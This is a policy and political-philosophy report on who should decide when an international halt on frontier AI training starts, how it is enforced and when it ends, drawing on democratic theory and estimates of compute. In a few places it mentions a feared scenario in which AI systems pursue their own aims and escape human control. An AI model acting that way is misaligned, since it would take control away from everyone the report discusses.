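# Who Should Decide on an International AI Halt: Everyone at Risk or the States Able to Build and Enforce

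## The decision at issue and two answers to who should make it

An international AI halt would be an agreement among states to stop AI training or research above a stated limit. Its proponents fear that humans could lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's, and they doubt that any company or country will stop alone while its rivals continue. If states agreed to a halt, someone would have to decide when it starts, how strict it is and when it ends. One tradition in democratic theory gives a say in that decision to everyone the danger threatens. A rival view leaves the decision to the few states that can build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) or stop others from building it.

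No international halt exists as of December 2026. The closest step toward one is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission asked UN members on 21 September to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call contains no limit on training, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The next day, at the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The 2026 talks on AI between Washington and Beijing have not produced a halt either.

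### What a halt would restrict

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft mainly limits compute, the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers would need approval and would be monitored during training. Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone could train freely.

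These are low limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. The draft would let people keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover operations much smaller than the giant data centres.

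The draft also restricts research, because a cap on compute alone would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, a level at which the draft requires no approval. So they would forbid work on better general-purpose training methods, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

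Other proposals would stop different things. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, wants every country to halt "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that US lawmakers unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. As a national law, it would not bind developers in China. It also could be lifted only by repeal, whereas Scher and colleagues mean their halt to end once the danger has passed.

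### The decisions inside a halt

"Who should decide on a halt?" runs together at least five decisions:

1. Starting the halt: whether to stop, and on what date or at what warning sign.
2. Setting its limits: how much compute, which research and which chips the rules cover, and when to tighten them.
3. Granting exceptions: which otherwise forbidden projects may go ahead, and under what supervision.
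4. Punishing breaches: whether someone has broken the rules, and what to do about it, from diplomatic protest and sanctions up to disrupting the project.
5. Lifting the halt: whether to end it, or to raise its limits so that stopped development may resume.

One body could hold all five powers, but there are reasons to split them. A state with a veto over starting a halt can keep AI development going, while a state with a veto over lifting one can keep development stopped. Someone who fears AI most would want a halt to be easy to start and hard to lift, and someone who fears stagnation most would want the reverse. Anyone who argues for giving some group "a veto over the halt" therefore needs to specify which decision the veto covers.

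The middle three are less technical than they look. If training methods improve despite the research ban, a fixed compute limit will allow more capable AI each year, so whoever can block an adjustment can weaken the halt. Exceptions can weaken it too, and a body that grants enough of them has gradually lifted the halt. Punishment requires speed, intelligence services and the means to hurt a violator, which most states lack, although a wider or more neutral panel could still decide whether a breach took place.

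Lifting the halt is probably the hardest of the five. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They add that leaders may want answers on unemployment and the concentration of power. Specialists can assess the track record, but expertise in machine learning does not settle how much remaining risk is worth taking for new medicines or faster growth.

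### Worldwide exposure, concentrated capability

In this debate, catastrophic AI risk means the chance that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away its control over its own future, because the systems pursue aims of their own or because people misuse them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that if so, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. AI researchers are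 divided too. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more once AI can outperform people at every task.

If the danger is real, a superintelligence that escaped control in California would threaten a farmer in Malawi as much as the engineers who built it. The benefits that a halt would delay also matter everywhere, although not equally. How much people can do about the danger or the delay depends heavily on where they live, and access to compute is the clearest measure of these differences.

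The most recent national figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. For an update on 27 October 2026, its analysts used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. They found 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The United States and China together have about four-fifths of the compute and about a fifth of the world's population.

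In May 2025 Epoch AI measured the performance of GPU clusters, large groups of AI chips that work together, and put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two shares and adds 5% for the European Union. The cluster data probably covered only a small part of the world's AI chips, since those in the *Blueprint*'s chart for October 2025 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. The gap between 15% and 10% should therefore not be read as a Chinese decline. The American share is roughly three-quarters by either method.

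Frontier training is even more concentrated. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute. Only 32 countries host AI-specialised data centres, and Africa and Latin America together have 3% of global AI compute, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). The Global South has 88% of the world's population.

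### The two claims

The democratic argument is that if anything gives people a right to a share in a decision, it is that the decision may kill them. Lifting a halt too early would impose a risk of death on some eight billion people, who could neither escape it nor be compensated afterwards. A government that takes such a risk with its own citizens' lives may at least answer to them at the next election. But most of the people at risk from American or Chinese AI have no vote in the United States, and nobody can vote the Chinese leadership out. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reason similarly that, because AI affects everyone, its development should arguably be under democratic control. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing a citizens'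 assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

The strongest version of the capability claim also aims to protect everyone at risk. A halt protects the farmer in Malawi only if it holds, and it holds only if the states able to break it choose to keep it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. Anthropic, a leading American developer, took a similar view in June 2026, saying that a real pause would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic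 calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each country is confident enough that the other is also constrained. On this view, a decision rule that lets a hundred states outvote the United States and China gives those two a reason to leave, and people are better off under a halt that works, even if they have no vote in it, than under one that fails.

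This second argument supports the conclusion that the United States and China must agree to a halt. To conclude that they alone should decide, its defenders must also show that the loss of speed or willingness from giving anyone else a say would outweigh the benefit. That may be true of only some of the five decisions.

### Persons, states and two kinds of capability

Anyone who demands that "the world" or "the major powers" decide is also making an unstated choice about what to count. The choice is among four units, which favour different parties.

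| Unit | What it counts | Who gains most from it |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Each human being, equally | India and China, with over a third of humanity between them |
| States | Each government, equally | Small states |
| Building capability | Power to train frontier models | The United States and China |
| Enforcement capability | Power to detect, deny or punish such training elsewhere | The United States, China and the places that supply chips and chip-making machines |

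The shift from people to states is the easiest to miss. An advocate may begin by appealing to the billions of people at risk and end by proposing a vote in the UN General Assembly, where only governments vote. Each of the 193 members has one vote, so Tuvalu, with some ten thousand people, counts for as much as India. Giving states equal votes may be defensible, but it needs a separate argument, because a principle about affected individuals does not justify it.

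The power to build frontier AI and the power to enforce a halt can also belong to different states. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands trains frontier models, yet a halt that relied on controlling chips would need both. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, so it would have no say in a vote of UN members. Even the United States, the strongest enforcer, has limited control over where chips go. It restricts exports of AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total compute. Proposals to give states votes based on their power to enforce should therefore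 consider how much of that power works in practice.

The table omits companies, although they hold much of the capability to build AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies also take part in AI diplomacy. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six governments in signing the 9 November declaration on AI safety that appears in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). But a halt here means an agreement between states, in which a company counts through the governments that can license it, tax it or shut it down.

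### Legitimacy and acceptance

Writers on global institutions use "legitimacy" to mean both an institution's right to make binding decisions and people's belief that it has that right. This report calls the first legitimacy and the second acceptance. Pollsters can measure acceptance, but a finding that most people would go along with a certain voting rule does not by itself prove that the rule is just.

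Legitimacy and acceptance can exist separately. If Washington and Beijing ran a halt between them and frightened people everywhere welcomed it, the arrangement would be accepted, but a critic could still ask what entitled two governments to decide for everyone else. A world assembly with the best possible claim to decide would be legitimate on the democratic view, but if neither Washington nor Beijing recognised it, it would have no means of stopping a training run. Acceptance still has practical value, because states that believe an authority has the right to decide are more likely to hand over chip records and admit inspectors without threats.

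## Who counts as affected by a catastrophic risk

The democratic answer rests on the affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, that what touches all needs the approval of all. Democratic theorists took up the principle in the 1970s to answer who "the people" are in government by the people, a question most of their predecessors had ignored.

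### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about who belongs to the group that decides, because a method for group decisions requires a group to exist already. He called this the boundary problem. Suppose some governments proposed a worldwide referendum on lifting an AI halt, and the US government replied that only Americans should vote on what American companies may build. Another referendum could choose between the two electorates, but someone would first have to choose the voters for that one, and so on without end.

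*The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius, 2018) gives a real example of such disputes in Northern Ireland, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist could both want a referendum and disagree only about who should vote in it. People in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic voted on the Good Friday Agreement, while people in Great Britain were represented only by their government.

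Arrhenius finds Whelan's conclusion too pessimistic. Majority voting is a method that cannot be used to settle who should vote in the first place. But democracy is also an ideal about who should have power over what, and people can use that ideal to judge an electorate without voting on it first. In another of his examples, the US government plans to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and holds a referendum on the site. Fallout from a site in Nevada would hit Americans, while fallout from a site by the Mexican border would blow into Mexico. Americans vote for the border. Every American had a vote and the count was honest, but the electorate was plainly the wrong one because it left out the Mexicans in the path of the fallout.

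### Goodin's argument for including everyone

"Affected" is harder to define than the fallout case suggests. The best-known attempt is by the political philosopher Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

1. States usually draw their electorates by territory and shared history. These matter only because people who live close together tend to affect one another's interests, so interests should define the electorate.
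2. The natural reading is that the voters should be those whom the decision actually affects. But which people it affects depends on which option wins. If approving a project would change only Anna's life and rejecting it would change only Ben's, nobody can say which of them was entitled to vote until the vote is over. The definition is circular.
3. The repair is to include everyone whom any option on the ballot would affect, so Anna and Ben both vote.
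4. Somebody chose the options, however, and that choice also affects people, including those whose preferred option never reached the ballot. They should have a say in the agenda.
5. Almost anything could be on an agenda, and a dollar spent on one purpose could have gone to any other. So Goodin would in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

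The circularity is especially bad for a halt. Suppose two governments lift it and nothing goes wrong. If only actual effects count, the farmer in Malawi never had a claim based on the danger, because it never harmed him. If AI does kill him, he had a claim all along, but it is too late to honour it. When the governments decide, nobody knows which will happen.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but thinks it defeats the principle's purpose. People wanted a guide to where one electorate should end and the next begin, and Goodin's reading sets no boundaries. It also does not identify a second-best electorate. If all of humanity cannot vote, it does not follow that the next-largest group should decide, since the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a vote by that group.

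For a halt, though, the argument can stop at step 3, because keeping the halt and lifting it are both options, and each would affect people everywhere. One can accept that Icelanders should have a say in this decision without accepting that they should vote on bus routes in Stockholm.

A more cautious version of the principle reaches the same conclusion, but with an awkward implication. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include in a state's electorate everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. The United States can permit or forbid frontier training, so the principle, applied literally, would give Malawians a vote in American elections. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, recount that Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form in 1970, heard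 much the same suggestion from a half-joking Latin American friend and wondered whether there was some wisdom in it. An international body with authority only over the halt would avoid this result, but Lagerspetz's point about second-best electorates would still apply to it. Adding three rich allies to a decision by Washington and Beijing would include more of the people affected, but the farmer might be no better off.

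### Exposure to a harm that may never come

With luck, most people threatened by a catastrophe will never suffer it. Angell and Huseby (2020) note in *The All Affected Principle* that any complete version of the principle must settle whether people count as affected only if a decision actually affects their interests, or also if it probably or possibly does.

The Barsebäck nuclear power plant stood on the south coast of Sweden, across the water from Copenhagen, and the whole city lay within 40 kilometres of it. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site, and the Danes had hardly any influence over it, although Arrhenius argues that they would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. The plant closed without one, but the Danes still seem to have had a ground for complaint while it was running. If they did, exposure to a risk can be enough for people to count as affected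 by it.

It is less clear how much exposure is enough. Lagerspetz's statement of the principle covers adults whose interests a decision is *likely* to affect significantly. A 2% chance of extinction is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, but few people would say it did not concern them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value, for that person, between the possible outcomes. This measure ignores probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of death counts as much as an even chance. Since almost any decision has some tiny chance of killing a stranger, this leads back to everyone voting on almost everything.

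A sensible test would combine the size of the harm with its probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. If lifting a halt too early carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 80 million. At a 0.01% chance, it would still be 800,000. A small probability therefore does not make the exposure trivial unless it is small enough to make the expected toll negligible.

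If the right to a say depends on the probability of harm, whoever estimates that probability also decides who gets a say. Goodin's argument does not remove this difficulty. If an AI company's experts made the estimate and found the risk negligible, most of the world would lose its say. The physicist Adrian Kent made a related objection in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), which addressed fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. He objected that the people in charge of the facilities chose which scientists to consult, and that the acceptable level of risk depended on those scientists' personal criteria.

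There is a way around the problem in the case of a halt, because lifting it exposes everyone to the danger if the danger is real, and keeping it needlessly delays new medicines and economic growth if the danger is imaginary. People who disagree completely about the odds can therefore agree that the decision affects the whole world. Lagerspetz might reject the point about delayed benefits, since he holds that only harms, not missed benefits, create a right to take part. But a halt forbids willing people to produce those benefits, and for a patient who would have lived to use a new drug, that is closer to a harm than to a failure to help.

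### A vote, a veto or protection

Being affected by a decision is different from having a right to vote on it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. If lifting an AI halt required the same consent from everyone at risk, any one of eight billion people could block it, and the halt would never end because somebody would always refuse.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to keep what is right in the idea of consent without this result. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. If this right were absolute, social life would be impossible, since anyone who drives a car endangers strangers. Hansson therefore allows the exposure only if it is part of a practice of risk-taking that aims at justice and works to the exposed person's advantage. That person must also have as much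 influence over the exposure as everyone in the same position can have without losing the benefits that justify the risk.

Both conditions bear on a halt. People in countries with almost no AI industry could reasonably doubt that renewed development works to their advantage, unless someone has arranged for them to share in the gains. Hansson's condition on influence does not support eight billion individual vetoes, because they would put the benefits of AI permanently out of reach. A worldwide majority decision would not have that effect, and neither would many arrangements that give people less influence. The condition therefore supports giving people a substantial say, and inconvenience to the frontier states is no reason to reduce it.

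Other philosophers would restrict what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving the outsiders a vote. If Sweden had built a reactor that could not harm Copenhagen, the Danes would not have needed a vote on it. Similarly, people in non-frontier states have less need for a vote on the danger while a halt holds, because the halt protects them, though they may still want a vote on its costs. They most need a vote when someone proposes lifting the halt, because every option then threatens somebody with a loss.

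Goodin proposed compensation as a fallback, since he thought a world electorate was not feasible. International law could oblige those who harm outsiders to pay for the damage. Frontier states could compensate others for the costs of a halt, for example by paying for medicines that AI might have made cheaper. But they could not compensate anyone if lifting the halt led to extinction.

### Those whom the rules bind

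The main rival to the affected-interests principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a rule binds. It draws on the idea, found in Rousseau and Kant, that free people give laws to themselves. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that women who could go to the scaffold should be able to enter the legislature. Supporters like the principle partly because it seems to match existing practice, in which Swedes, but not Danes, vote on Swedish law.

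Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the principle sympathetically but still find serious problems with it, which they set out at length in an earlier working paper in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). The principle can include too many people. US law, for instance, purports to forbid anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists, so the whole world should apparently vote on it. The principle can also exclude people who should have a vote. If a law against water pollution binds only polluters, then only polluters may vote on it, and the people who drink the water may not. One could reply that the law binds everyone conditionally, since anyone who runs a factory must not pollute. But this gives the drinkers a vote because they might one day own a factory, when the reason that matters is that the factory might poison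 them.

Some defenders of the all-subjected principle would give the vote to anyone bound by a significant share of a country's laws. Goodin and Arrhenius reply that counting laws is pointless, and that judging which laws are significant means asking how much they affect people. They conclude that the all-subjected principle is best treated as one part of the affected-interests principle, and that the rest of that principle is needed to supplement it.

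A halt treaty covering every state would bind governments, which would in turn bind their people. If the ban on large training runs binds everyone, including people with no current means to attempt one, it binds a farmer in Malawi as much as OpenAI, and both should have a say in starting the halt and setting its limits. If it binds only those able to break it, the electorate shrinks to a few companies and the owners of large chip clusters, which few people would want.

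The principle works worst for lifting the halt, because doing so frees developers from a duty and imposes no new duty on anyone. People outside the industry could claim a vote only on the ground that the old rule had bound them too, even though their real complaint is that lifting the halt might kill them.

Subjection does matter when a halt is enforced against states that never agreed to it. If the United States and China agreed a halt and then cut off chips to a third country, or sabotaged a data centre there, its people would be coerced under rules they had no part in making. In the working paper, Goodin and Arrhenius call it presumptuous to claim to bind people over whom one has no authority, and doubly presumptuous to do so without giving them a vote. This objection would hold even if the halt made those people safer. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter in the same volume as Warren's,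 treats neither principle as a solution for every case. That fits a halt, since exposure is the better ground for a say in lifting it and subjection is a good ground for a say in how it is enforced.

### Children and future people

About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Lagerspetz restricts the principle to competent adults, and he counts representation as participation only where the people represented can authorise their representatives. On this view, an advocate for children might improve a decision on AI, but the children would not have taken part in it.

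Future people are harder to include. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th century*, says elections have a "presentist bias" because only people alive now can vote in them. Tännsjö uses this to argue against the affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so Tännsjö concludes that the principle is wrong, or at best utopian.

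Tännsjö replies that political decisions do not affect distant generations at all. He relies on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after three centuries, Parfit thought, a community might contain nobody who would have been born under a different policy. Someone who owes a worthwhile life to a decision is no worse off because of it. People who never come to exist are no worse off either, because there is nobody to harm.

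If Tännsjö is right, the loss of all later generations, which some philosophers regard as the worst part of extinction, gives no one a stronger claim to a say. He does not conclude that the loss is unimportant, because he thinks an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. He also thinks decisions about the distant future need a different model of democracy, in which the aim is to find the right answer instead of adding up interests.

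That model has a mathematical basis in Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. With 101 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. So the model supports a worldwide vote only on questions that ordinary people tend to get right. They may not tend to be right about whether a method for controlling superintelligence works. They seem more likely to be right about how much danger is worth accepting for faster progress, although it is doubtful that this question has a correct answer.

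Others would appoint proxies for future people. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius imagines "guardian angels" who vote on their behalf, and finds that some versions of the scheme amount to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being. Tännsjö illustrates this with a vote in which every possible person has a representative, so eleven billion people with lives barely worth living outvote ten billion very happy ones. Weighting each vote by how much the person stands to gain or lose reverses that result, but a large enough population with lives barely worth living would still win. In a vote on a halt, the angels could also outnumber the living many times over, and the decision would depend on whoever appointed them.

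A more modest approach distinguishes those who should benefit from those who should take part. In *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, Saad (2024) objected to the UN advisory body's formula that AI should be governed "by and for the benefit of all", because infants, future people and animals cannot govern. Saad would keep governance inclusive for those who can take part and add a duty to consider those who cannot. For a halt, that could mean requiring an assessment of the effects on later generations without giving them seats in the decision-making body. This may be enough, because the danger could arrive within the lifetimes of people who can already vote.

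### Legitimacy in AI governance and in the study of extinction

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Erman and Furendal argue that the legitimacy of AI governance depends on how decisions are made, not only on their outcomes, and requires at least a democratic minimum in that process. They conclude that much of existing global AI governance lacks important properties that legitimacy requires. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they add that control by a few powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies. They call for robust legal frameworks and for structures through which the people affected by AI can influence its regulation.

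By this standard, a halt that the US and Chinese governments ran alone would lack legitimacy even if it prevented a catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about survival might still want the halt, but its success would not prove that the two governments had the right to decide.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a similar demand in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of research on existential risk. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group with unusual moral views has shaped the field, and that those views influence what it counts as a catastrophe. A common definition of existential risk, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also uses, is a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. People with different values can disagree about what that potential is. A permanent halt might itself be an existential catastrophe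 to someone who hopes that trillions of people will one day settle the galaxy with the help of superintelligence, but not to someone content with a good life on Earth.

So even honest experts could not set the conditions for lifting a halt without choosing between such visions. Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic control would therefore hold even if the experts bore all the risk themselves, whereas arguments from exposure would not. Democratic control does not guarantee caution, though, because a world electorate might worry less about extinction than the experts do and value cheap medicine more.

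### Whether the principle is workable

Fung and Gray open their introduction to the Cambridge volume *Empowering Affected Interests* by describing a novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries benefit, while others get worse storms. The countries harmed have no democratic way to object, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. Although fictional, the example bears on whether a way of making decisions is workable, since people who have no say in a decision that endangers them may look for other ways to stop it.

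Critics usually object that the affected-interests principle is too broad to use. Warren, who defends the principle in the same volume, answers three versions of this objection. One is that a worldwide electorate would be so large, and its members so weakly connected, that an individual's say would mean nothing. Warren replies that a single world electorate doesn't have to decide everything. Separate bodies can deal with separate issues, as many UN agencies and treaty organisations already do, and a body for the halt could be one more.

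The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raises a second objection, that several suitors may care deeply about whom a woman marries without being entitled to a vote on it. Warren agrees, and limits the principle to essential interests in developing one's own life and in governing it, alone and with others. The suitors' disappointment doesn't involve an interest of this kind, and giving them a vote would violate the woman's interest in governing her life. Death clearly qualifies, as does a permanent loss of human control over the future, because it would end self-government for everyone.

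The last complaint is that everyone would have to vote on everything. Goodin himself draws this conclusion, which critics treat as a reduction to absurdity. Warren answers that it follows only if every effect creates an equal right to vote. Claims to influence should grow with the interests at stake, and voting is only one kind of influence. Fung and Gray list others, including protest, the right to speak in a council, and laws that require decision-makers to review how their choices affect outsiders.

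These replies work better for a halt than for most decisions, because a halt is a single, global issue and the interest at stake is about as essential as any. But the more kinds of influence count as a say, the more easily a frontier state can claim to have provided one. The United States and China could commission a review of how lifting the halt would affect Africa, invite comments on it, and then do what they had already planned. That would satisfy the weakest reading of the principle without giving the farmer in Malawi the power to prevent anything.

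## How much say each affected person should have

The danger from AI may entitle everyone to some say in lifting a halt, but not necessarily an equal say, because a decision can matter far more to one person than to another. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which proposed taller buildings to create more affordable housing. Suppose 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, and accepting the proposal is worth 100 to each of them. The other 90% own homes and worry about property values, so rejecting it is worth 1 to each. With equal votes, the proposal fails by nine to one, and for every 100 residents the city gives up benefits of 1,000 to secure benefits of 90.

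The renters could vote, but they lost because their votes counted no more than those of people with little at stake.

### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey propose replacing the ideal of equal power with the principle that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one option than under another. They measure stakes by how well a person's life goes, not by money alone. Feeling strongly about an issue does not increase a person's stake in it.

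Equal votes are then right whenever stakes are roughly equal, as they may be among the citizens of one country in a general election. The principle also explains why a town decides its own local affairs, and why nobody votes on what another person may think. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, because people outside the electorate have a weight of zero. If the US and Chinese governments alone decided to lift a halt, about four-fifths of humanity would have zero weight in that decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle calls for some kind of world government, since so many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

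Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the principle by appeal to respect, autonomy and consequences. Philosophers often argue that equal respect for people requires equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this argument assumes roughly equal stakes. Where stakes are very unequal, equal votes mean that people who are hardly affected can outvote people with much to lose, which is itself a form of disrespect.

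The argument from autonomy is that people control their own lives better if they have the most power over the decisions that matter most to them. If everybody had an equal vote on everything, they would have equal but little autonomy, because the collective would decide every detail of their lives. The argument from consequences is that votes weighted by stakes select the best option, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer a theorem to support it.

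### The theorem on weighted votes

Let I<sub>i</sub>(x) stand for how well person i's interests fare under option x. The theorem measures the social good of x by adding up over all people:

W(x) = Σ f(I<sub>i</sub>(x))

The function f rises more slowly the better off a person already is, so a given gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. If f is a straight line, W is the ordinary utilitarian total. In a vote between options x and y, person i's vote has the weight

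w<sub>i</sub>(x, y) = |f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|

This is how much the choice affects person i, for better or worse. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, weighted majority voting ranks the options exactly as W does.

The proof is short. Option x wins if the people who do better under x have more total weight than the people who do better under y. Each person's weight is the size of their gain or loss, so x wins exactly when the total gains from choosing it exceed the total losses, which is when W(x) is greater than W(y).

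The result also rules out a paradox of majority voting. Suppose the options are to keep a halt's compute limit, raise it tenfold or lift it altogether. With equal votes, one majority might prefer keeping the limit over raising it, another raising it over lifting it, and a third lifting it over keeping it. Whoever set the order of the votes could then determine the outcome. Votes weighted as the theorem requires cannot produce such a cycle, because they follow a single numerical ranking.

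To get this result, someone has to compare different people's gains and losses on one scale, separately for each pair of options. For example, a country that mainly wants larger medical models might gain a great deal from a tenfold increase in the limit and almost nothing more from removing it. Its votes should therefore count for much more in a choice between keeping and raising the limit than in a choice between raising and removing it.

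The theorem also assumes that the best option is the one with the largest sum. Someone who thinks no amount of extra comfort for some people can justify killing others will reject W, and the theorem gives that person no reason to reconsider. The theorem also doesn't include probability. A decision about lifting a halt has to use expected gains and losses, so the weights depend on an estimate of the risk.

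### Separate weights or an equal budget of votes

Angell and Huseby also want votes in proportion to stakes, assessed separately for each decision. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different one of them, while the other two would mildly prefer that it fail. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, but with weighted votes all three pass, and each person gets their way on the decision that matters most to them. Angell and Huseby favor weighted votes because they think people should, as far as possible, shape their own lives.

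On this view, votes could be divided differently for each of the five decisions within a halt. For example, workers in Taiwan's chip factories would have a large stake in the rules on chips but perhaps only an ordinary stake in which medical projects get exceptions.

In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They think that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. Each person would therefore get the same total voting power and could divide it among all the decisions that affect them. Someone with property in Australia and the United States could vote in both places, but each vote would count for only a fraction. Goodin and Tanasoca want to prevent people with more material interests from getting more voting power overall.

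Angell and Huseby reject this with the case of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. France has more influence on world affairs than Sweden, so Albert's vote gives him more power than Brita's gives her. Both fall in love with people in Australia, which gives them the same interest in its border rules. Equalising their total power would require giving Albert's vote on those rules less weight than Brita's, although the rules affect them equally. Angell and Huseby call this resource fetishism, meaning that it equalises votes for the sake of equality, without regard to what votes are for.

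Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal would give people in non-frontier states more voting weight on a halt. An American already votes for one of the world's most powerful governments, so under the proposal her vote in a world body would have to count for less than a Malawian's. A better reason for the same adjustment, which Angell and Huseby could accept, is that the American already has some power over the halt itself through US elections. But if her other votes concerned only schools and roads, they would be no reason to reduce her say on a danger that threatens her as much as anyone.

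### An example with invented numbers

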